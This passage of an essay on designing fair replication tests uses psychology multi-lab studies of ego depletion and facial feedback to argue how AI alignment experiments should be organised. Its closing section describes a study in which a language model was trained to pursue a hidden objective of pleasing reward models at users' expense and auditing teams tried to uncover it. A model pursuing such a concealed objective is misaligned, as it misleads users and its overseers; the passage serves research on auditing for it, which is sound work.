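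7. Keep the teams apart until their results are in. A bug or a fashionable approach can otherwise spread from one team to the rest.
8. Let the teams compare and criticise their work, and publish the first results alongside any corrections. Other teams may spot a fault that the builders missed, and readers can still see what each team found alone.

### Who decides what counts as a fair test?

Step 2 has caused some of the fiercest arguments in psychology. A common format there is the registered replication report, in which many laboratories repeat one published study using the same protocol. The Association for Psychological Science's *Registered Replication Reports* explains that the journal sends the plan to the original authors before anyone collects data, when reviewers still have a reason to improve the test instead of attacking the result. The journal publishes the results whatever they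 are and invites the original authors to comment.

One such report, *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016), tested the idea that self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. Its 23 laboratories tested 2,141 people and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations (95% interval −0.07 to 0.15). To use up their self-control, participants had to press a button when a word contained an "e" that was not next to another vowel.

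Roy Baumeister, who had helped introduce the theory, had approved this task. Baumeister and Vohs (2016) objected afterwards, in *Misguided Effort With Elusive Implications*, that it did not require self-control. In the usual version, people first get into the habit of crossing out every "e" and then have to resist it, but these participants had no habit to resist. The project had allowed only computerised tasks that did not depend on language or culture, which ruled out everything Baumeister suggested. He and Vohs wrote that their approval had meant "Sure, go ahead", not that the test was definitive.

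Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, defended the test as fair. They argued that people under time pressure must suppress an urge to respond to any "e", and that sceptics had not rigged the project, since all but one of the laboratories had predicted an effect. But both sides wanted further tests with several different tasks, and they were right, because a 24th laboratory using the same task could not have answered the objection. Nine of the 13 papers behind Holzmeister and colleagues' estimate of population heterogeneity were reports of this kind. Because results varied little between laboratories, their average can be precise even if the shared protocol is poor.

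Flaws that original authors see in a test's design may not explain why the test fails, which is a reason not to give those authors a veto. *Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) revisited ten repeat studies whose designs the original authors had criticised in advance. Only one of the ten had found a significant effect. The team revised the designs, put them through expert review, and ran the old and new versions in several laboratories. The median correlation was 0.04 with the old designs and 0.05 with the revised ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. In these ten cases, at least, the criticised designs explained almost none of the shortfall.

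*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) tested the original authors' advice more directly by randomly assigning 21 laboratories either to follow a procedure developed with original authors or to design their own from the published article. Neither group reproduced the effect, which was that thinking about death makes people defend their country's values. The project therefore could not show whether advice helps, because that would have required an effect that at least one group could reproduce.

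On this evidence, original authors should advise but not have a veto. It would also help to ask them how likely this particular test is to succeed if their idea is sound, which is more precise than asking for their approval. If they say 80%, a failure will count heavily against the idea. If they say 10%, a failure should lower a 50% belief only to 47%, and the organiser should look for a better test before running this one.

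### Changing the suspect part

Baumeister and Vohs had promised a new project with better tasks. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) used tasks that experts in the field had suggested and the participating laboratories had rated for effectiveness and practicality. Each laboratory used one of two protocols. In one, people crossed out letters, with or without a change of rule, and then tried to trace puzzles, two of which were impossible. In the other, they wrote a story, with or without a ban on the letters "a" and "n", and then estimated quantities such as the number of seeds in a watermelon.

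The 36 laboratories tested 3,531 people and found an effect of 0.06, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14. Believers in the theory had helped choose the tasks this time, yet the result had hardly changed since 2016. The task used in 2016 therefore became a much less plausible explanation for that year's result.

The project also recorded how hard people found the first task. The two groups differed by 3.09 standard deviations in the writing protocol and 0.46 in the letter protocol, yet the effect on later self-control was 0.01 for writing and 0.12 for letters. This makes it harder to blame the failure on tasks that were too easy. A supporter could still reply that the demanding tasks made people only 0.24 standard deviations more tired. *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* (Englert and Bertrams, 2021) rejected this test as uninformative too.

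The plan left less room to argue about the analysis. Vohs's team had specified in advance which participants to exclude, which removed 30% of them. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant, and without the plan a supporter could have reported that as a success. Stating the expected effect size also helped, because 0.08 is far below the team's prediction of 0.30.

Changing the suspect part led to a different result for the facial feedback hypothesis, which holds that smiling makes people feel happier. In the classic experiment, people rated cartoons while holding a pen in their teeth, which forces a smile, or in their lips. When seventeen teams repeated it with 1,894 people, the two groups' ratings differed by only 0.03 points on average, according to *Kinds of Replication*.

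*An Audience Facilitates Facial Feedback* lists four departures from the original study that all 17 teams shared. The teams used new cartoons, kept contact with the experimenter to a minimum, filmed the participants, and asked only about the emotional side of humour. *Facial feedback on the perception and memory for emotional faces* describes a later experiment in which the effect appeared without a camera but not with one. But an analysis of 137 earlier studies found facial feedback effects whether or not researchers had openly filmed people, so it is doubtful that the camera caused the teams' failure.

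Supporters and critics then designed a test together, and ran it with 3,878 people in 19 countries (Coles, March and colleagues, 2022, *A multi-lab test of the facial feedback hypothesis*). Some participants copied photographs of smiling actors, others moved particular facial muscles on instruction, and others held a pen. On a happiness scale spanning six points, smiling added 0.49 points with the photographs, 0.40 with the muscle instructions and 0.04 with the pen. The main analysis excluded everyone who showed any awareness of the hypothesis, which makes it less likely that participants were reporting what the researchers hoped to hear.

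The 17 failures were therefore evidence about the pen task more than about smiling. Coles's team added the pen task only after reviewers had commented on the plan. Without it, the new participants, the online format or any other change could have explained the success. An alignment organiser who suspects that a benchmark is flawed should likewise use it in some attempts and a new one in the others.

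### Could the test have detected a success?

Some projects build the positive control into the experiment. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) worked with supporters of the two rival theories. Everyone agreed in advance on which results each theory predicted and how to interpret a failure to find them. Researchers with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data. They recorded brain activity with three methods, each used in at least two laboratories.

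Global neuronal workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when an image appeared and another when it disappeared. The burst at disappearance was mostly missing. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* points out that insensitive equipment can't explain the missing burst, because the same sites had responded strongly when the image appeared. A team that searches a language model for signs of deception could run a similar check by planting a known deceptive behaviour and seeing whether its method finds it.

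*The role of active inference in conscious awareness* notes that when critics and supporters must agree on a test for which every side has a prediction, they may settle on a question that matters little to any of the theories. Ferrante's group dealt with this by giving more weight to predictions central to a theory. Supporters and critics of sparse autoencoders could easily agree on probing as a test, but Marks would say that it tests something else.

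### Number or variety?

Under the earlier assumptions, five failures on the same suspect benchmark lower a 50% belief in the idea to 26.2%. Two failures with no shared flaw lower it almost as far, to 26.5%. Three lower it to 17.8%, which is lower than any number of failures on the suspect benchmark could bring it.

Nobody can guarantee that a new benchmark is sound. Suppose instead that an organiser has six attempts to divide among several benchmarks, and that each benchmark independently has a 30% chance of a fault that makes success impossible. If all six attempts fail, the resulting belief in the idea is as follows.

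| Benchmarks | Attempts on each | Belief after six failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.12 |

Adding a second benchmark brings more than half of the possible improvement. After that, varying something else, such as the model or the starting code, is probably better. With six attempts, the organiser can vary several components at once by mixing the combinations. If only one attempt succeeds, it will be hard to tell why, but the teams can find out afterwards by swapping components.

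These figures assume that the benchmarks' faults are unrelated. Two benchmarks built from the same questions would count as little more than one.

### When is one large attempt better?

Every extra attempt also takes money and time from the others. Suppose an organiser can afford 100 tuning runs. If the idea is sound and the benchmark works, an attempt succeeds 80% of the time with all 100 runs, 60% with 50 and 10% with 20. Each attempt has its own benchmark, again with a 30% chance of a fault. If every attempt fails, belief in the idea falls from 0.5 to 0.31 after one attempt with 100 runs, to 0.25 after two with 50 runs each, and to 0.41 after five with 20 runs each.

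Two attempts are best here because they protect against a bad benchmark and still get enough tuning. Five are worst, since badly tuned versions would probably fail even if the idea were sound. Benchmarks aside, the failure of five attempts with a 40% chance of success each would be as informative as the failure of one with a 92% chance, which few single attempts could offer. But if each of the five had only a 10% chance, their joint failure would be as informative as the failure of one attempt with a 41% chance.

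An organiser can estimate which situation applies by running a pilot and plotting the score against the number of tuning runs. If the score is still rising steeply at the number of runs each team would get, there are too many teams.

Psychology studies of working memory training show the risk of spreading effort thinly. *Reliable gains?* discusses research on whether this training raises intelligence. More than ten groups produced 24 results in about six years, many from samples too small to detect a realistic effect. *Description, prediction and causation* describes one remedy for small samples, "radical randomization", which means running many tiny experiments that differ on purpose and analysing them together. Combining results this way works for random error, which tends to average out, but not for poor tuning, which usually lowers scores.

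A single large attempt also makes sense when people suspect that every standard version is too weak. Radel, Gruet and Barzykowski (2019), in *Testing the ego-depletion effect in optimized conditions*, ran one improved experiment in which people spent an hour on a task that required suppressing automatic responses. The researchers measured self-control before and after the task, and gave people time to learn the test first. A failure under such conditions is harder to blame on a weak task, but every part of the design still reflects one team's choices.

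### Registering attempts and keeping teams apart

Registration is useful only if failed attempts also get published. Chambers and Tzavella (2022), in *The past, present and future of Registered Reports*, describe how some journals arrange this. Reviewers assess the plan before the results exist. Once they approve it, they can't reopen arguments about the methods, and editors can't reject the paper because of its results. The review form for *Revisiting the Belief in the LOSN* (2023) also has reviewers check whether the plan includes positive controls, while the researchers can still add them.

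The organiser of a set of alignment attempts could keep a public list of them, with the date each one began and how it ended. Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies*, recommend reporting how many analyses were withdrawn or left out, and why. The reason matters because a team running out of funding is weaker evidence against an idea than a team stopping because nothing worked.

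The guidance also advises analysts not to discuss their work until they have all submitted first reports, and organisers not to reveal which answer they expect. Working separately in this way dates back at least to 1857, when four scholars each translated an Assyrian inscription that none of them had seen before, to test whether anyone could read the language. Their translations agreed closely, which would have been much weaker evidence if they had compared notes. With AI agents, organisers can go further by assigning each one a different direction.

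Teams that work separately may waste weeks on a fault that another team has already found. A reasonable compromise is to let teams report suspected faults to the organiser, who can correct the shared materials for everyone and record the change.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues followed several of these steps in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to do whatever it believed would score highly with the reward models used to train chatbots, even when this made its answers worse for users. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three identified the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour.

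Because the researchers had planted the objective, a team that found nothing had missed it. In an ordinary audit, finding nothing could also mean there was nothing to find.

The three auditing teams that succeeded had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth, which failed, could only send the model messages and read its replies. An overall success rate of three in four would therefore combine results from two different levels of access. Three successes with full access are still few. Even if teams with that access succeeded only 37% of the time, all three would succeed about one time in 20.

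The fourth team's failure is weak evidence that access matters. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail anyway, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with restricted access. The training data gives another reason to think access helped, because it included documents about the reward models' supposed preferences. But the team may have had less luck or chosen a worse strategy, and a single attempt can't separate these explanations. Giving the same team full access afterwards would help, although it would also have had more time by then. A better design would randomly assign several teams to each level of access.

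If all four teams had failed, the fourth team's failure would have added little evidence against auditing with full access, because it would have been likely even if such auditing worked well. The other three failures would have counted for more, but they would all have come from one model with one planted objective, which might have been unusually hard to find. The three successes are also limited evidence, since the objective might have been unusually easy to find. Planting different objectives in several models would address both problems.
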